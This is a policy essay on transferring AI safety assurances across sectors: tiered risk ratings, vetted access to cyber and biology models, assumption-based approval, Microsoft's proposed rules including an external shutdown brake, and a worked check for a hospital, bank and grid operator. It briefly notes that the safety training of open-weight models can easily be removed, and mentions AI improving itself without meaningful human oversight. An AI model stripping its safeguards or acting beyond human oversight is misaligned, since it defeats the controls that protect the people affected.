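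But using the maximum can also be too lenient, because it ignores how risks combine. A system that scores 2 on every scale stays in Tier 2, although its moderate skill, autonomy and consequences could together be more dangerous than a single 3. The threshold formula multiplies the number of uses, the failure rate and the size of each loss.

The proposal's rule on removable safeguards may conflict with its aim of keeping simple models open. Assessors may provisionally move a system up a tier if someone has shown that its safeguards can be removed. Read strictly, this could move many harmless open-weight models out of Tier 1, because users can easily remove their safety training. To avoid this, an assessor would have to ask whether the model is dangerous without its safeguards.

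Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. These bodies would need advice from each sector. Their examples of high-consequence domains include aviation, defence and control of critical infrastructure, but not medicine, so someone would have to decide which tier the dosing adviser belongs in.

A regulator could keep the four ratings but let each one trigger its own safeguard, instead of taking their maximum. High autonomy would require a limit on what the bank's agent may approve. A dangerous domain would require a local test, and dangerous capability would require checks on users. The signature checker would need a test in the control room, but the operator could run the checker on any computer.

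### Access by vetted user

A developer can also block a dangerous ability for the public but allow it for people who have good reason to use it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that vetted users have been able to apply for since October 2026.

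| Tier | What users may do | Main checks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigate attacks, analyse malware and confirm flaws | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, and secure logins | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Attack systems with permission, to find weaknesses | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of professional testing | Up to 75 per organisation | Two weeks |
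| Specialized | Test critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Also proof of authority to test them, and a detailed review with the US government | Up to 25 per organisation | None |

Our grid operator would probably get Defense access, which is enough to confirm a flaw in its own software. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier.

OpenAI's tiered cyber programme works in a similar way. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the May version, in which the specialised model was trained mainly to refuse less and wasn't meant to be much better at hacking than the ordinary one. Users could therefore get quite different help from models of similar ability, which a capability score would not have shown. OpenAI has since released more capable cyber models. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber,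 was at first available only to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, November 5, 2026).

In biology, OpenAI checks organisations more than individuals. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. The organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to monitor for it, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also generally cover OpenAI's costs if a third party claims damages because someone used the organisation's access in breach of the terms. This liability gives a university a strong reason to be careful, but a small laboratory may not be able to take it on.

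An identity check can't show what someone plans to do. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of when models refuse biology questions, lists this among the obstacles to vetted access, along with shared passwords, fake credentials and uneven oversight across institutions.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and ten of them are malicious. The identity check catches nine of the ten but also turns away 5% of the honest applicants, so one attacker gets in and about 500 honest people are refused. If thieves take over one in 1,000 of the remaining 9,500 honest accounts each year, about nine or ten more attackers gain access annually. Securing accounts could therefore matter more than improving the identity check. Both companies require phishing-resistant logins for their most permissive access.

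The programmes leave out some people and organisations that need help. Individual researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team access, and a new testing firm with no accreditation or track record will struggle to qualify. A rural hospital may have no staff who could use the access. It could hire an approved security firm, but the firm needs separate approval to serve customers, and the hospital usually sees only the firm's finished work.

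Governments complicate the choice of who gets access. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the June 2026 order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders in allied countries will need the same restricted abilities and will need to control them independently. A Danish grid operator faces many of the same hackers as an American one, but might have to wait for the US government to decide whether it gets access.

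Some evidence suggests that vetted access helps defenders find flaws. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier access programme, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated critical or high in severity. The partners' figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

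Finding a flaw protects an organisation only once someone repairs the flaw and the organisation installs the repair. When it launched a wider cyber defence effort in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A better way to measure success would be to compare how long serious flaws remain open at organisations with access and at similar organisations without it. This comparison is urgent because an unrestricted model can match a restricted one within months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

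Vetting also does nothing about ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose.

### Approval with stated conditions

A chipmaker often finishes a chip before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, lets the company develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The company makes assumptions about the chip's job, the safety level it must meet and the protection the rest of the car will provide. It designs and tests the chip under these assumptions and gives carmakers the list. Each carmaker must check that the assumptions hold in its own car. If an assumption doesn't hold, the carmaker has to change the car, have the chip changed or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

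For example, the chipmaker might assume that a steering chip can safely switch itself off after a fault. That is reasonable in a car with ordinary power steering, because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, with more effort. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, switching off the only steering chip would leave the driver with no steering. The chip's test results are still correct, but this car's maker can't rely on them without adding a backup.

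The first Ariane 5 rocket broke apart after its 1996 launch because nobody had checked an old assumption. Its engineers reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that could not handle a sideways speed above a certain value. The original engineers had left out a protection against this because Ariane 4 never reached that speed early in its flight. Ariane 5 followed a different path and reached it about 37 seconds after launch. The backup computer ran the same software, so it failed too. Tests with Ariane 5's planned path could have revealed the problem on the ground.

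An AI supplier could similarly state that a particular version of its dosing model errs less than once in 1,000 prescriptions, provided that the patients are adults, their records are complete and in English, and no other tools are connected. The hospital could use this result without repeating thousands of general tests. It would still have to check that its records meet the conditions, keep using the same version, and test the model separately before using it for children.

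This design best fits the problem of moving a safeguard between sectors, because it shows what each new user still has to establish. It is also demanding. If a claim depends on ten independent assumptions, and each has a 95% chance of holding at a given hospital, the chance that all ten hold there is only about 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>). The supplier can also list only the assumptions it has noticed. Epic's sepsis alarm, for example, depended partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis, which an honest supplier could easily have missed.

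Carmakers also have advantages that many AI users lack. A chip has a fixed design and a fairly narrow job, and a carmaker employs engineers who can check the assumptions. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the assumptions for every use, so specialised suppliers would have to make the claims about dosing or lending. Small hospitals could share the cost of checking those claims, as long as each tested the conditions that vary locally.

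### Microsoft's combination

Microsoft's proposal *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on December 8, 2026, combines several of these designs. It calls for mandatory government tests of models at the "true frontier" before release. The results would help determine which safeguards or limits apply. Cloud companies and developers would check who is getting large amounts of computing power or unusually dangerous abilities, which would extend vetting beyond individual programmes.

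Microsoft also wants controls at the point of use. Every AI agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. At the bank, a named person would answer for the loan agent, and the agent couldn't open parts of the payment system it doesn't need. These rules would be useful in every sector, and they don't require agreement on one scale of capability.

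High-consequence systems would also have an external "safety brake" that can pause or shut them down. The effects of using it would differ across our three organisations. If the bank stops its loan agent, applicants wait. If the hospital stops its dosing adviser, pharmacists have to take over, which is safe only if enough of them are on duty. If the grid operator stops an agent halfway through a switching plan, it may leave a line overloaded. Like the steering chip, the agent can't safely switch off in every setting, so the grid operator would have to design a safe stopping point for each stage of the plan.

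Microsoft's proposal is weaker on open-weight models. It would exempt them from the mandatory tests to spare smaller developers (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*). But some open-weight models come from large companies and are very good at hacking. Choosing which models to test by their abilities, rather than by how developers release them, would close this gap.

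Microsoft also proposes limits that would apply regardless of vetting. Constantin reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants private companies barred from building AI applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. These are good candidates for a common rule because the harm would reach many sectors at once. Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. The law would affect Microsoft's own business, which includes building models and renting computing power to other developers. Because Microsoft could meet the new duties more easily than a small competitor, the details should be examined, though this isn't a reason to reject the idea.

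Government tests of the most severe risks would still not identify the worse dosing model. Microsoft's accountable owner could identify it, but only if they know what to check.

### A transfer check for the hospital, bank and grid

The check below combines these designs with some ideas from safety cases. No regulator has adopted it. Its four steps are to list the assumptions behind the original safety claim, test each one locally, make someone responsible for it, and decide in advance what will trigger a review. The table gives two assumptions for each organisation, though a real list would be longer.

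| | Hospital | Bank | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | Records are complete. Pharmacists catch 90% of errors | Applicants resemble those in the test. An officer reviews each decision | The simulated network matches the real one. Staff can safely stop the model |
| Local tests | Compare records with patients' charts. Add wrong doses to practice prescriptions | Compare errors across groups. Review a sample of refused applications | Check the network map against the equipment. Interrupt simulated plans at every stage |
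| Owner | Chief pharmacist | Head of model risk | Control-room manager |
| Triggers for review | A new model version, a new group of patients or fewer pharmacists | A new loan type, a recession or more authority for the model | New equipment, new tools or an unexpected outage |

Each owner needs the authority to stop using the model, and the time to do the tests.

Suppose the hospital's chief pharmacist adds 100 wrong doses to a set of practice prescriptions and the staff catch only 80. With the figures from the threshold formula, the permitted failure rate falls from one in 100 to one in 200. This puts the weaker dosing model, which errs once in 200 prescriptions, exactly at the limit. The hospital could choose the better model or give its pharmacists more time, and either would probably be cheaper than the injuries.

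The bank has to look for creditworthy applicants it refused, because its ordinary records will show who failed to repay a loan but probably never who would have repaid one. Experienced officers could review 500 refused applications without seeing the model's decisions. For stronger evidence, the bank could lend to 200 of the applicants its model refused. If 30% of them defaulted at an average loss of $4,000, the test would cost $240,000, so the bank might prefer to start with smaller loans. It should also repeat the check before the model starts approving loans alone, because without officers to catch half the errors, the model's permitted failure rate would halve to one in 200.

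The grid operator can't approve the model as planned, because checking its permitted failure rate of one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 plans. But the operator could change the safety architecture by adding an independent simulator that rejects dangerous plans and misses at most one in 500. The engineers already catch half of the faulty plans, so at most one in 1,000 faulty plans would get through. The model's permitted failure rate would then rise to one in 100, which takes about 300 plans to check. The simulator would need its own test, in which it must catch every one of about 1,500 varied faulty plans.

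That calculation holds only if the model, the simulator and the engineers make different mistakes. If they all use the same outdated map of the network, all three will miss a line that a crew connected last week. The control-room manager should check the map whenever equipment changes, and stop using the model's plans for that part of the grid until the map is correct.
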